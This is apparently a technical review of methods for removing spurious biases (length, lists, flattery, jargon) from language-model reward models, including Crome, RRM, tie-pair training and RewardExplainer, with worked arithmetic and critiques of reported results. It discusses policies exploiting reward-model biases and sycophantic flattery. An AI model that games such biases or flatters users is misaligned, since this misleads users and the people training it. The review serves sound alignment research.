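Reber and colleagues tested this with an attribute that should have no effect, whether a film review starts with a vowel. They added typing errors to the reviews that started with one. One of these reviews began with "It", had errors in 30% of its words, and scored −7.6 on FsfairX. GPT-4o rewrote it to begin with "Great" and also corrected the spelling, which raised the score to −5.6. When GPT-4o rewrote the review again to begin with "It", the spelling stayed correct and the score stayed at −5.6. Comparing the original with the first rewrite suggests that an opening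 vowel lowers the score by 2 points, while comparing the two rewrites correctly shows no effect.

The same thing happened across the whole dataset. As the researchers added more typing errors, the single-rewrite estimate fell further below zero, while the double-rewrite estimate stayed close to zero. The second rewrite doesn't always matter this much. When the researchers measured the effect of length on a sentiment classifier, even the single-rewrite estimate stayed near zero.

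Comparing two rewrites, instead of an original and its rewrite, can greatly change the estimate of a reward model's length bias. The appendix includes eight randomly sampled answers that GPT-4o made longer or shorter before reversing the change, with scores from ArmoRM, another open reward model. Between the original and the first rewrite, the longer version scores higher in all eight cases, by 0.019 on average. Between the two rewrites, the longer version scores higher in only five cases, and its average lead is 0.002. Some of the originals were sloppy forum posts, and GPT-4o's tidying seems to account for much of the apparent preference for length, though eight answers are too few for a reliable estimate.

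Reber and colleagues likewise found much smaller length effects on several leading reward models when they used double rewrites than when they compared the average scores of long and short answers. They suggest that length bias may be mainly an artefact of comparing averages in this way. This is a fair warning about tests that split a benchmark by length, but it does not explain why policies wrote longer answers after training against reward models, as Singhal and colleagues found. A double rewrite also does not isolate pure padding, because asking for a longer answer usually adds content too.

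The cancellation assumes that the score is additive, as in the algebra above, and that the rewriter's accidental changes do not depend on the direction of the rewrite. The second assumption is reasonable for spelling but fails for length and clarity. If GPT-4o adds words to make an answer clearer and removes them to make it less clear, the two rewrites still differ in length. RATE therefore removes the effects of the rewriter's general habits, but not the effects of changes that come with the edit itself.

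Crome trains on original answers paired with single rewrites, so one answer in each pair has the oracle's style. There is some protection against this bias, because the oracle's text wins in every improvement pair and loses in every degradation pair. Suppose a change in quality is worth q points and the reward model adds a bonus of s for the oracle's style. The winner then leads by q + s in improvement pairs and q − s in degradation pairs. With equal numbers of both, learning to prefer that style does not, to a first approximation, reduce the training loss. Verification and filtering could make the numbers unequal, and the developers do not report how many pairs of each kind remain.

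### Crome's audit of its pairs

The ICLR version of *Robust Reward Modeling via Causal Rubrics* audits the causal pairs for side effects on length, sycophancy and refusals, but not on formatting.

The developers plotted the winner's length minus the loser's for each pair. The differences cluster more tightly around zero than in the original comparisons, and the developers see no unusual shift towards long winners. They conclude that the pairs do not reinforce a preference for verbosity.

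The chart supports a weaker conclusion. A tight cluster is expected when each rewrite starts from the answer it is paired with. The horizontal axis runs from −600 to +600, so a small but consistent bias toward longer answers, such as the 17-word difference in the global-warming pairs, would be hard to see.

A reward model can learn from small differences if they are consistent enough. In the simple model where length is the only feature the reward model detects, the fitted weight on length would rise from 0.62 to about 2.1 if the longer answer won eight times out of nine instead of 65% of the time. Real causal pairs also differ in quality, which would reduce that weight. The share of pairs in which the longer answer wins would therefore be more informative than the chart, but the developers don't report it.

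GPT-4.1 mini scored answers for sycophancy, meaning flattery, praise and agreement that reinforce the user's opinion, from 1 (least) to 5 (extreme). The improved answers scored about as low as the rejected answers they came from, so improving an answer on its criteria did not noticeably make it more sycophantic. These scores don't measure tone in general, because a cheerful opening such as "Sure, I can definitely help you with that!" need not flatter the user or endorse an opinion.

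The refusal results are much less clear. The developers used GPT-4.1 to find prompts that asked for dangerous or illegal help, and measured how often the answers were refusals. They drew samples of 500 examples and repeated the procedure three times.

| Answers to unsafe prompts | Refusal rate | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|
| Originally preferred | 17.2% | 9.5 points |
| Originally rejected, then improved | 21.3% | 13.3 points |

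The developers take the higher rate as evidence that Crome can steer a model towards safer behaviour, but the gap is only 4.1 points. If the standard deviations describe the spread across three independent runs, the standard error of the gap is about 9.4 points, more than twice the gap. The data are compatible with no difference or with a difference in the other direction.

Variation of that size would arise if each sample contained only about 10 to 16 unsafe prompts. Counts that low are plausible because unsafe prompts are rare in UltraFeedback. A larger set of unsafe prompts would give a clearer answer.

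To measure the effect of the rewrite, the improved versions of the rejected answers should be compared with the same answers before the oracle improved them, not with the preferred answers. Without the number of refusals among the original rejected answers, even a reliable gap would not show how many refusals the oracle added.

### Counterfactually augmented data and its critics

Training on deliberately edited examples is older than reward models for chatbots. In *Learning the Difference that Makes a Difference with Counterfactually-Augmented Data*, Kaushik, Hovy and Lipton (2019) asked crowd workers to edit texts so that the correct label changed but as little else as possible did. For example, a positive film review became a negative review of the same film. A classifier trained only on the original reviews might learn to associate horror films with bad reviews. With the edited reviews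 added, the same horror film appears under both labels, so genre no longer helps to predict the label.

The same mechanism can erase useful features, which is the best-known objection to the method. Suppose that 100 reviews praise the plot, and 80 of them are positive. An editor flips the verdict of each review by changing only its comments on the acting. The combined set now has 200 reviews that praise the plot, 100 positive and 100 negative, so praise for the plot no longer predicts the verdict. The classifier learns to rely on the comments about the acting, which the editor changed, and to ignore those about the plot, even though the plot matters too. Nitish Joshi and He He make this objection in *An Investigation of the (In)effectiveness of Counterfactually Augmented Data* (2021).

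The objection is weaker for reward models that score each answer separately, because anything both answers share cancels out when their scores are compared. If the oracle changes an answer's accuracy but not its completeness, training on the pair shouldn't lower the model's weight on completeness. Crome's main version takes both answers as input together and predicts which is better, so the cancellation isn't guaranteed. It is also trained on the original comparisons, in which completeness still helps to predict the winner.

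Part of the objection remains, because the reward model learns nothing from the causal pairs about a quality that no rubric mentions. Even a listed quality gets little coverage if the oracle keeps making the same edit, as it did when it added the heat-trapping sentence under three criteria. The original comparisons could compensate for this, but after filtering they are only about 29% of Crome's training data.

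Experiments on edited data have had mixed results. *Counterfactually-Augmented SNLI Training Data Does Not Yield Better Generalization Than Unaugmented Data* (2020) tested the method on natural language inference, where a model decides whether one sentence follows from another. Adding edited examples to a small starting set improved results on unfamiliar data, but adding a similar number of ordinary examples worked just as well. The improvement coincided with a greater variety of word sequences in the data, which suggests that variety mattered more than the counterfactual design. The edited examples could also make models less robust on deliberately difficult test items.

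This result makes the choice of baseline important. If a reward model trained with causal pairs beats one trained on fewer examples, the extra data alone might explain the improvement. A fairer baseline would add the same number of ordinary comparisons.

One possible answer to the objection is to make broader edits. *NeuroCounterfactuals* (2022) describes an automatic method that rewrites film reviews freely rather than changing as few words as possible. On most tests with unfamiliar data, classifiers trained with these rewrites did better than those trained with the crowd workers' edits. The human edits remained better for classifying other human-edited reviews, possibly because the training and test texts were alike. The experiments suggest that narrow editing is part of the problem, but they covered only sentiment, so they do not overturn the negative result for language inference.

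Crome's oracle can also change more than a minimal edit would, such as by adding an explanation or rebuilding a table. This freedom, along with criteria that change from prompt to prompt, should make the pairs more varied. But the more text the oracle changes, the harder it is to keep length, tone and the other criteria fixed. For example, the accuracy improvement to the global-warming table covers much more than a one-word correction would, but it isolates accuracy less well because it also makes the answer 50% longer.

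## Pairs labelled as ties, and the training loss

Because the oracle's rewrites often change an answer's length along with its quality, Crome adds neutral pairs, in which two different answers are labelled as a tie. The target probability is 50% for each answer, so a reward model that adds points for length has a higher loss when one answer in a tied pair is longer than the other.

It is hard to find two answers that deserve a tie. If one is slightly more accurate, training on the tie label teaches the reward model to disregard accuracy. One way to make such a pair is to rewrite an answer without changing its quality. Another is to attach both answers to a prompt that neither addresses, which makes them equally useless.

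### Answers to other prompts

*RRM* (Liu, Xiong and colleagues, 2024), short for "robust reward model", paired answers with other prompts before Crome did. It distinguishes a contextual signal, meaning how well an answer serves the prompt, from context-free artifacts such as length, bold text or a stock opening. Ordinary preference data cannot reliably separate the two, because both answers in a pair always address the prompt. Moving an answer to a different prompt removes its relevance but leaves its artifacts unchanged.

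For each comparison, the method draws two others at random. The three comparisons contain six answers, which form 15 pairs when all are treated as answers to the first comparison's prompt. One of these pairs is the original comparison. In eight pairs, only one answer was written for that prompt, and it is labelled the winner. In the remaining six, neither answer was written for it, and the pair is labelled a tie.

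The eight pairs with a winner already weaken the link between length and winning. The off-topic losers include as many former winners as former losers, so on average they are as long as the answers that beat them. In the original data, the winner was longer about 60% of the time, while in RRM's data the lengths of winners and losers are roughly balanced. The labels rely on the assumption that an answer which lost its original comparison is still acceptable for its own prompt. *Adversarial Training of Reward Models* (2025) also reports that comparing answers with random ones from other prompts is effective.

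### Three kinds of neutral pair

Crome's main version keeps the ties from this scheme and leaves out the pairs in which an on-topic answer beats an off-topic one. To make these ties, called irrelevant-query neutrals, it takes two answers that already form a pair, either from the original data or from the oracle's rewrites, and attaches both to an unrelated prompt. *Robust Reward Modeling via Causal Rubrics* gives an example in which two answers discuss the themes of *The Chances*, an English comedy from 1621, and the new prompt is a programmer's question about the difference between RS232 and RS485, two standards for serial communication. The pair is labelled a tie because neither answer helps with that question.

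The June 2025 preprint presents keeping the pair together as a way to remove credit for surface features that change along with a causal attribute. For example, if an oracle's rewrite made an answer clearer and 30 words longer, training on the causal pair rewards both changes. The neutral pair contains the same 30 extra words, but under a prompt where clarity about the original subject doesn't matter. Neutral pairs made from the original comparisons are meant to cover the other surface features.

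The developers also tried two kinds of neutral pair that keep the original prompt. For a causally aligned neutral, the oracle rewrites the rejected answer to match the preferred answer's content, but its style should stay the same. The rewritten answer ties with the preferred one. For a paraphrase neutral, the oracle rewords an answer without changing its quality, and the two versions tie.

Both methods depend on the oracle getting the quality exactly right. An aligned answer may still lack a detail, and a paraphrase may lose one. The developers add that paraphrases may not vary in the ways real answers do, and that aligning the content also changes some of the style meant to stay fixed. Irrelevant-query neutrals need no rewriting, so they avoid these errors.

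Tie labels can still be debatable. Suppose one answer explains how to make a weapon, the other refuses to, and both are paired with an unrelated prompt about serial ports. Neither answer is useful, but most people would call the refusal better. The tie label trains the reward model to score them equally.

### A loss for ties

The Bradley–Terry model extends easily to ties. Let Δ be the score of the first answer minus the score of the second. If the first answer is the winner, the loss is −log σ(Δ). A tie has no winner, so its loss is the average over the two possible labels:

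−½ [log σ(Δ) + log σ(−Δ)].

This is smallest when the two scores are equal, where it is log 2 ≈ 0.693. At Δ = 2 it is 1.127.

The derivative shows how hard the loss pulls on the scores. A label that favours the first answer contributes σ(Δ) − 1, and the opposite label contributes σ(Δ). Their average is

σ(Δ) − ½,

which is zero when the scores are equal. At Δ = 2, the label that agrees with the reward model pushes the scores apart with a strength of 0.12, and the label that disagrees pulls them together with a strength of 0.88. The net effect is a pull of 0.38 towards equality.

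Crome's complete loss adds the two kinds of pair:

L = Σ −log σ(Δ) + λ Σ −½ [log σ(Δ) + log σ(−Δ)].

The first sum covers the original comparisons and the causal pairs, and the second covers the neutral pairs. The developers set λ = 1, so one tie counts as much as one pair with a winner. In Crome's main version, the network may produce Δ directly instead of subtracting two scores.

The ICLR version of *Robust Reward Modeling via Causal Rubrics* has an extra minus sign in front of the second sum in this equation. As printed, the loss would train the model to separate tied answers. A tie would contribute −0.693 to the loss at Δ = 0 and −1.127 at Δ = 2, and the loss would keep falling as the gap grew. The extra sign is almost certainly a misprint, because according to the text below the equation, the term encourages Δ ≈ 0.

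The effect of ties is easy to calculate in the simple case where a reward model detects only length and long answers win 65% of the time. Without ties, the fitted bonus for a long answer is 0.62. Adding an equal number of ties between long and short answers has the same effect on the fit as lowering the winning share to 57.5%, which gives

w = ln(0.575 / 0.425) ≈ 0.30.

With twice as many ties as comparisons, the bonus for length falls to 0.20. The ties weaken the correlation but don't completely remove it. This calculation assumes that the reward model gives the same length bonus on every prompt, including the ones that the answers do not address.

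### Which pairs survive the filter

The reward model learns little from most of the added pairs, so both methods filter them. Liu and colleagues first train a plain reward model on the original comparisons. They compare the probability it gives that the first answer wins with a target, which is 1 if that answer should win, 0 if it should lose, and 0.5 for a tie. They keep the pair if the difference is at least 0.2. Crome's cut-off of 80% for causal pairs amounts to the same rule.

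Suppose the plain reward model gives one of the two answers about *The Chances* a 75% chance of winning under the prompt about serial ports. That is 0.25 away from the target of 0.5, so the filter keeps the tie. At 60%, the distance would be 0.10 and the filter would remove it. The distance from the target is also the size of the loss's derivative, both for ties and for pairs with a winner, so the filter keeps the pairs with the largest derivatives under the plain reward model.

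For ties, a distance of 0.2 corresponds to a score gap of about 0.85. The filter drops a tie that exposes only the length bonus of 0.62, because that bonus gives the long answer a 65% chance of winning, only 0.15 from the target. If the long answer also gains 0.4 for bold text, the total gap is 1.02 and the filter keeps the tie. Moderate biases therefore tend to reach the training data only in combination, which is a weakness because best-of-N sampling can exploit even a very small bonus.

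RRM starts with about 700,000 comparisons and creates 14 new pairs for each. It scores a random half of the new pairs and ends up with 2.4 million training examples in total, so roughly a third of the scored pairs were kept. Crome creates ten causal pairs and ten neutral pairs for each original comparison, which expands the data to 21 times their original size. Filtering reduces this to about 3.5 times.

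### What the extra data cost

By the developers' figures, Crome's 600,000 rewrites cost $120, which is 40% of the $300 it cost to train RRM for 15 hours on eight A100 processors. The $120 covers output tokens at $0.40 per million. It does not include the prompts that the oracle reads, and it does not appear to include verification.

To check whether extra data explains Crome's advantage, the developers trained RRM on 50% more data. RRM's average on RewardBench barely changed, from 82.53% to 82.55%, and stayed well below Crome's.

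Irrelevant-query neutrals add nothing to the generation cost. Causally aligned neutrals need only one rewrite per comparison, and 60,000 more rewrites of the same average length would cost about $12 in output tokens. This difference is too small to be a reason to prefer one kind over the other.

### Why ties shrink a spurious weight

In *Spurious Correlation Learning in Preference Optimization*, Moya, Semendinger and colleagues (2026) develop a theory of how ties affect training. They study DPO with a policy whose preferences depend on a weighted sum of features, some causal and the rest spurious. This is mathematically the same as fitting a Bradley–Terry reward model with a linear score.

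Take one feature of each kind, quality and length. Each is +1 if the winner has more of it than the loser and −1 if it has less. Let μ_q and μ_l be the averages of these values over the data, and let ρ be the average of their product. When the score differences are small, the fitted weight on length is proportional to

(μ_l − ρ μ_q) / (1 − ρ²).

Length can gain weight in two ways. Longer answers may win more often, so that μ_l is above zero, or length may be correlated with quality, so that ρ is not zero and some of the weight that belongs to quality goes to length. More data from the same source does not help, because the averages stay the same.

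If long answers win 65% of the time, μ_l is 0.65 − 0.35 = 0.3. With ρ = 0 and β = 1, the formula gives a weight of 0.6, close to the exact value of 0.62.

By the theorem, the weight on spurious features is "generically" nonzero whenever either effect is present, but the two effects can cancel. Suppose that annotators look only at quality and choose the better answer 80% of the time, and that the longer answer is the better one in 75% of pairs. Long answers then win 0.75 × 0.8 + 0.25 × 0.2 = 65% of the time, so μ_l = 0.3. Since μ_q = 0.6 and ρ = 0.5, μ_l − ρμ_q = 0.3 − 0.3 = 0, and length gets no weight.

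In the discussion of *Tie training can make DPO/RLHF-trained AIs generalize better*, a post about the paper, one of the researchers makes a stronger claim, that the spurious weight appears even if the labels perfectly match true quality. It does not appear in this example. Length gets weight only when it helps to predict the label beyond what the measured quality already predicts, as it does when annotators favour long answers or quality is hard to measure. Both are common enough that the theory remains relevant.

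Moya and colleagues propose adding pairs of equally good answers that differ in spurious features, with the winner chosen at random. On average, random labels give exactly the tie loss above, so developers can use these pairs without changing their training code. If ordinary comparisons make up a share s of the data, and the squared spurious differences are v times as large in the ties as in the comparisons, the spurious weight shrinks to at most

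s / (s + (1 − s)v)

of its former size. This simple form holds when the spurious features are uncorrelated with one another and vary equally, and when a further technical condition holds. With as many ties as comparisons and v = 1, the factor is ½, which agrees with the fall from 0.62 to 0.30. With 30% ties and v = 5, it is about a third. The formula matched the results in experiments with linear models.

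The theory doesn't apply exactly to a small neural network, but the pattern there was similar. On test data with the spurious correlation reversed, the network's accuracy without ties stayed around 25% as the training set grew from 2,000 to 128,000 comparisons. With 25% ties, it reached about 70%.

The researchers also trained Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct, a small language model, to choose between two hotels. The better hotel depended on properties such as price, distance and star rating. Others, such as the age of the building and the size of the lobby, were irrelevant but had a correlation of 0.99 with the hotel's value in the training data. The accuracies were:

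| Training data | Same correlation | Correlation removed | Correlation reversed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Comparisons only | 92% | 74% | 64% |
| With ties that differ little in irrelevant properties | 91% | 82% | 77% |
| With ties that differ strongly in them | 92% | 83% | 87% |

The models trained with ties saw more data, which could be a confounder. However, the two sets of ties were the same size, and the one with larger differences did ten points better when the correlation was reversed, which the amount of data can't explain. The proportion of ties used is less clear. The post gives 30%, but the paper's definition of its mixing parameter would make it 70%.

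All these tasks are artificial, and the researchers knew which features were spurious when they built the ties. In ordinary data, someone has to judge whether two answers are equally good. The post suggests letting annotators declare a tie, or asking a language model to change an answer in many ways without changing its quality and then checking the result. The second is close to Crome's paraphrase neutrals.

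Forcing annotators to choose between nearly equal answers would be riskier, because a small preference for length could then decide the label. A reader of the post objected that judges who see only how good an answer looks will label equally good-looking answers as ties, even if their actual quality differs. The researchers agreed that ties cannot correct a bias that the most careful available judge shares.

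### Choosing and labelling the ties

In a follow-up, *Selective Tie Learning*, Moya, Matlia and colleagues (2026) studied which ties are worth including. A tie between answers that the model already scores equally teaches it nothing, because the derivative of the loss is zero. They therefore trained a model on ordinary comparisons and selected the ties whose two answers it scored furthest apart. On a similar hotel task with the correlation reversed, accuracy was 92.1% with 500 ties chosen this way and 74.6% with 500 chosen at random. On a second task, in which safe answers usually contained more emojis in training and fewer in the test, accuracy was 68.4% with the selected ties and 59.3% with random ones.

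These results support filters like those in RRM and Crome, which also keep the ties with large gaps. But in both tasks the researchers could change the irrelevant features directly, so they had good reason to trust the labels. With paraphrases, a large gap may instead mean that the oracle damaged the answer, in which case the filter would keep a mislabelled pair.

*Style-Debiased DPO* (2026) replaces random labels with labels that always oppose the bias. If winners tend to have a certain style, the answer without that style wins every added pair. The method weights these pairs so that the average difference in style across the whole dataset is zero when training starts. Each pair has a stronger effect than a tie, but it keeps changing the scores after the bias is gone and can create the opposite bias, whereas a tie has no effect once the scores are equal. The method relies on limited training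 to prevent this, and the paper does not test random labels for comparison.

### What an irrelevant prompt can teach

Moya and colleagues' main experiments use ties between two options for the same request. Crome's irrelevant-query neutrals use answers that serve no request at all, and a reward model can satisfy those ties without giving up its preference for length. Suppose that it computes

reward = relevance × (quality + b × length),

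where relevance is 1 for an answer that addresses the prompt and 0 for one that does not. Under an irrelevant prompt, both answers score 0 whatever the value of b. Every tie is perfectly satisfied, the derivative is zero, and training has no reason to change b. When the answers return to the prompt they were written for, the longer one still gets its full bonus.

The result is different if length counts regardless of relevance:

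reward = relevance × quality + b × length.

Irrelevant-query neutrals can remove a length bonus b that applies to every prompt, because the longer answer then scores higher even under an irrelevant prompt, and training on the ties pushes b towards zero. They do not remove a bonus that applies only to relevant answers, since it does not affect the scores in these pairs.

Real reward models probably have some of both. The plain reward model must prefer one answer under some irrelevant prompts, because otherwise no such tie would survive the filter. Training can correct those preferences either by reducing b or by making the reward model better at detecting that neither answer fits. The second may well be easier. A network that already follows instructions should have little trouble distinguishing a play from a serial port, and Liu and colleagues expected most of their added pairs to be too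 easy for the reward model. Crome's main version takes both answers as input together, so it could learn to predict 50% whenever neither fits the prompt.

RRM's other pairs, which match an on-topic answer with an off-topic one, do not close this gap. If a reward model scores on-topic answers as quality + b × length and off-topic answers as 0, it ranks the right answer higher for any b that keeps the first score positive. Liu and colleagues offer a proof that their data remove the direct effect of artifacts on the preference. But their contextual signal can depend on the answers as well as the prompt, so the proof does not rule out a length bonus reserved for relevant answers, which can count as part of that signal.

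The theory of tie training leads to the same conclusion. A tie reduces a feature's weight only if the two answers differ in that feature. Under an irrelevant prompt, the product of relevance and length is zero for both answers, so these ties don't change its weight, b. Causally aligned and paraphrase neutrals do push b towards zero, because both answers are relevant. If the answers match in quality, the score gap is b times their difference in length, and the loss is lowest at b = 0.

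### Comparing the neutral pairs

Crome's developers trained a reward model with each kind of neutral pair and one with causal pairs alone. Their charts show the differences from RRM in percentage points:

| Neutral pairs added to the causal pairs | RewardBench average | Hard chat | Reasoning | reWordBench average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | +3.5 | −7.0 | +7.0 | +9.2 |
| Irrelevant-query | +5.4 | +0.7 | +7.2 | +8.1 |
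| Paraphrase | +3.3 | −7.6 | +6.8 | +9.9 |
| Causally aligned | +3.4 | −5.3 | +4.5 | +12.5 |
| Irrelevant-query and causally aligned, in equal parts | +4.6 | −1.1 | +5.7 | +11.3 |

Only the mixture beats causal pairs alone on both benchmarks, although the paper says that all the neutral variants outperform them. On RewardBench, the paraphrase and causally aligned versions score slightly lower than causal pairs alone, but differences of 0.1 or 0.2 points are too small to matter. On reWordBench, which tests robustness to rewording, the version with irrelevant-query neutrals scores 1.1 points lower than causal pairs alone, even though the developers chose it as the main version and describe it as the most robust.

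The 1.1-point difference may be noise, since RRM's average on reWordBench is 64.68% in one of the paper's tables and 63.92% in another. So the chart doesn't establish that irrelevant-query neutrals reduce robustness to rewording, but it gives no evidence that they improve it.

The tie pairs help mostly on hard chat, where adding them raises the score by 7.7 points over causal pairs alone. This is far more than the variation between training runs, which had a standard deviation of 0.4 points for Crome and 0.9 for RRM. Scores in the other three RewardBench categories, including safety, change by 0.3 points or less, so the debatable ties between harmful answers and refusals don't seem to have done noticeable damage.

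Many of the hard chat items contain a polished wrong answer that responds to a similar but different instruction. A reward model that has learned to check relevance will score such an answer low, even if it still rewards polish in answers that fit the prompt. We would therefore expect hard chat to improve if irrelevant-query neutrals mainly teach relevance. The improvement could also be explained by the model rewarding polish less in general, but that should have helped on reWordBench too.

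Causally aligned neutrals show nearly the opposite pattern, with the largest improvement on reWordBench (3.3 points over causal pairs alone) but a recovery of only 1.7 points in hard chat. This fits the argument that ties between relevant answers directly discourage surface preferences. These neutrals also lower the reasoning score by 2.5 points, possibly because the oracle sometimes fails to make a wrong solution as good as the right one, and the tie then trains the reward model to overlook an error. Paraphrases have little effect on either benchmark.

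An experiment by Liu and colleagues also suggests that irrelevant-query ties have little effect on answer length. They removed the ties from RRM and kept the pairs in which an on-topic answer wins. Policies trained with the two versions wrote answers averaging 1,723 characters with the ties and 1,722 without. Nearly all of RRM's effect on length therefore came from the other pairs.

None of this measures b directly, since even reWordBench is a weak test for a preference for padding. A more direct test would add padding to answers that address their prompts and compare how much the score rises in models trained on each kind of neutral pair. The Crome paper reports results on items whose correct answer is the shorter one, but only for the complete method, so they don't show how much the ties contributed.

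## Pairs built against a bias that is already known

Crome's causal pairs change an answer's quality and are meant to leave its surface features unchanged. The opposite approach is to choose a surface feature, such as padding, and add it to the answer that lost the original comparison. The other answer is still better, so the new pair gives the reward model an example in which the padded answer loses.

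Suppose that the better answer leads by q points on quality and that the reward model adds a bonus of b for padding. If only the loser is padded, the lead shrinks to q − b and the loss on the pair is

−log σ(q − b).

Training on pairs built against a named bias lowers the bonus b directly, with a strength of 1 − σ(q − b), which is 0.41 for q = 1 and b = 0.62. In an ideal causal pair, both answers are equally padded, so the bonus cancels and training on the pair does not change b.

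### Length, formatting and tone

*RewardExplainer* (He, Wu and colleagues, 2026) illustrates length bias with a user whose model used to reach 68% accuracy. After an update, the user expects about 70%, with a variation of about 2 points between runs, and asks what performance to expect. The original answer is "You can expect around 70% accuracy." The padded version adds a sentence that restates it. To make a training pair, the padded version must be paired with a better answer that is marked as preferred, such as one that also gives the likely range of 68% to 72%.

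Bharadwaj and colleagues illustrate formatting and tone biases with answers to a question about the benefits of exercise. One answer names better heart health, stronger bones and improved mood in a sentence, and its rewrite puts the same three benefits in a numbered list. In a pair built against list bias, the list would be rejected in favor of a paragraph that explains how exercise helps the heart. The rewrite for tone praises the user's "insightful question" and adds that exercise aligns "perfectly" with good health. It would be rejected in favor of a plain answer with more information.

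Researchers can also make the named feature the only difference between two answers. Kim, Oh and Lee (2025), in *Mitigating Length Bias in RLHF through a Causal Lens*, generate pairs of answers with the same content but different lengths, and pairs with different content but about the same length. They count two lengths as equal if both fall in the same fifth of the length distribution. The first kind of pair exposes a preference for length, and the second gives the reward model no large difference in length to rely on. They report that training on these pairs reduced length bias. They assume that any preference between two answers of equal length reflects content, but formatting or tone could also explain it.

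### Early synthetic data

In *Simple synthetic data reduces sycophancy in large language models*, Wei, Huang and colleagues (2023) used the idea to train a language model without a reward model. They turned labelled examples from 17 public datasets into true or false claims, such as the claim that "this movie is great" expresses positive sentiment. In each prompt, a fictional professor agrees or disagrees with the claim and asks the model for its view. The right response depends only on whether the claim is true.

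They also removed every claim that the model got wrong when no opinion was attached. A model that cannot tell whether a claim is true cannot predict when the right response will match the user's opinion, so it may learn to respond at random. When the user endorsed false sums such as 1 + 1 = 956446, a model with 62 billion parameters was almost always right after training on filtered data but behaved erratically after training on unfiltered data. The smallest model, with 8 billion parameters, ended up agreeing with every false sum. On questions of opinion, where nothing is objectively correct, the four models repeated the user's view 4.7% to 10.0% less often.

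In these data the user's opinion is independent of the truth, so training on them neither rewards nor punishes agreement itself. Most later methods for reward models abandoned this balance and put the unwanted feature only in the rejected answer.

In *OffsetBias*, Park, Jwa and colleagues (2024) identified six patterns that mislead language-model judges, including length, concreteness (a preference for figures and citations) and familiar knowledge (a preference for well-known facts over what the instruction asks for). They then asked GPT-4 to write wrong answers that showed a specified bias, but had trouble getting answers that were hard to reject. Asking for a specified error worked better. In one example, an otherwise sound description places the kookaburra, an Australian bird, in Korea.

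In a second method, the losing answer was GPT-4's response to a slightly altered instruction. The winning answer was a weaker model's response to the original instruction, or an existing reference answer to it. The losing answer was thus usually more polished, but it was off-topic. After filtering out unusable answers and pairs that two models already judged correctly, Park and colleagues were left with 8,504 pairs.

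Park and colleagues trained a reward model on these pairs together with older data, then merged its weights with those of FsfairX. The merged model's RewardBench score rose from 85.8% to 89.8%. Hard chat improved most, from 65.1% to 80.7%, and reasoning rose from 86.4% to 90.6%, but ordinary chat fell from 99.4% to 97.2%. On a set of handmade tests, the merged model ranked 14 of 17 length items correctly, up from 7, but only 7 of 12 familiar-knowledge items, down from 11. These samples are tiny, but the drop in familiar knowledge fits the fact that the pairs did not target each bias separately. Park and colleagues describe the dataset as a collection of counterexamples that introduces an opposite bias, and they advise against training on it alone.

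### The gap between reward models and people

A reward model that scores long answers higher may simply reflect what its users prefer. Bharadwaj and colleagues therefore compared reward models with people on the same pairs, for length, list structure, jargon, flattery and vagueness. They made the pairs with the double-rewrite method from *RATE*, so that both answers showed the effects of GPT-4o's rewriting. For each feature, three people judged each of 100 pairs, and the majority vote determined the human preference.

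They report skew and miscalibration. Skew is how often the reward model picks the version with more of the feature, which should match how often people pick it. Miscalibration is the share of pairs on which the reward model and the human majority disagree. A reward model can have the same skew as people and still disagree with them on many pairs. For example, both might choose the flattering answer half the time, but on different questions. That is roughly what happened with flattery, where miscalibration was 40.6% even though the reward models chose flattery no more often than people did.

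To reduce each bias, the researchers selected comparisons from the Skywork training data in which neither answer showed the relevant feature. They had GPT-4o rewrite the losing answer to add the feature and left the winning answer unchanged. They made between 500 and 1,000 such pairs per bias and fine-tuned four reward models on them. For the structure and jargon biases, they also added some ordinary comparisons.

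Average miscalibration fell from 39.4% to 32.5%, and the average gap in skew between reward models and people fell from 20.5 to 10.0 points. RewardBench scores barely changed. Results differed greatly between features, though.

The two changes together also give a rough idea of whether the reward models changed their minds in the right places. Suppose that every changed choice went from the version with the feature to the version without it. If a share p of those changes agreed with people, then

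fall in miscalibration = fall in skew × (2p − 1),

because each good change removes a disagreement and each bad one creates a new one. Solving for p gives the last column:

| Feature | Change in skew (points) | Change in miscalibration (points) | Changed choices that agree with people |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vagueness | −29.8 | −22.7 | 88% |
| Jargon | −25.8 | −17.0 | 83% |
| Length | −15.2 | −3.4 | 61% |
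| List structure | −10.0 | +4.7 | 27% |
| Flattery | −7.9 | +3.8 | 26% |

People chose the longer version in only 33.7% of pairs, so changing the reward models' choices at random would have agreed with people about as often as the training did. The models came to favor long answers less, but there is no sign that they learned when length is useful. People preferred the list in roughly nine out of ten pairs, and the reward models started with the same skew. Training made the models favor lists less than people do.

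These estimates are rough. The 95% interval for the change in miscalibration on length runs from −17.8 to +11.0 points, and only the intervals for jargon and vagueness exclude zero. The intervals are probably too wide, because they were calculated as if the results before and after training came from separate samples, when both came from the same pairs.

### From a discovered bias to training pairs

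Bharadwaj and colleagues chose their five features by hand, but *RewardExplainer* adds a step that searches for such features. It trains a small language model, the explainer, to read two answers and describe why a particular reward model scored one higher. The explainer first learns to imitate descriptions written by GPT-4o. A second round of training then favours a description if adding the behaviour it describes to the lower-scoring answer raises that answer's score, and removing the behaviour from the higher-scoring answer lowers that answer's score.

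In one example, the prompt states that FM systems are used for entertainment and asks what is used for entertainment. The candidate description is that the higher-scoring answer begins by naming its source. Adding "According to the statement" to the lower-scoring answer raised its score from −1.820 to −0.621, and removing the phrase from the higher-scoring answer lowered its score from 2.266 to 0.863. But even after both rounds of training, only 38% to 48% of the explainers' descriptions passed this test in both directions, so a plausible description still needs testing.

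The debiasing procedure then has four steps:

1. The explainer describes 50 preference pairs scored by the target reward model. A description survives only if the reward model disagreed with the human choice on that pair and the description passes both tests. GPT-5.5 merges and filters the survivors into a short list of biases.
2. For each bias, the researchers sample 500 comparisons from the Skywork data, and GPT-4o rewrites the losing answer to add the bias while changing as little else as possible.
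3. A separate GPT-4o call sees the two answers in random order. It has to find that the original winner is still better in substance, that the winner lacks the bias and that the rewritten loser has it.
4. The researchers mix the remaining pairs with an equal number of ordinary comparisons and fine-tune the reward model for three epochs (passes through the data).

For RM-Mistral-7B, an open reward model, the list had six biases: padding, polished language, restating the user's context, broadening the scope, assertive wording and precise-sounding statements of confidence. These give 3,000 rewrites, of which about a quarter (775) survived. The final sets had 811 pairs for FsfairX and 528 for a small Skywork model.

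Each reward model also had a control version, fine-tuned on the same total amount of ordinary data. The table gives accuracy in per cent:

| Reward model | Training | RewardHackBench | JudgeBiasBench | JudgeBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FsfairX | None | 70.2 | 62.6 | 58.6 |
| | Ordinary pairs | 74.8 | 65.1 | 59.4 |
| | Half debiasing pairs | 77.8 | 70.4 | 60.3 |
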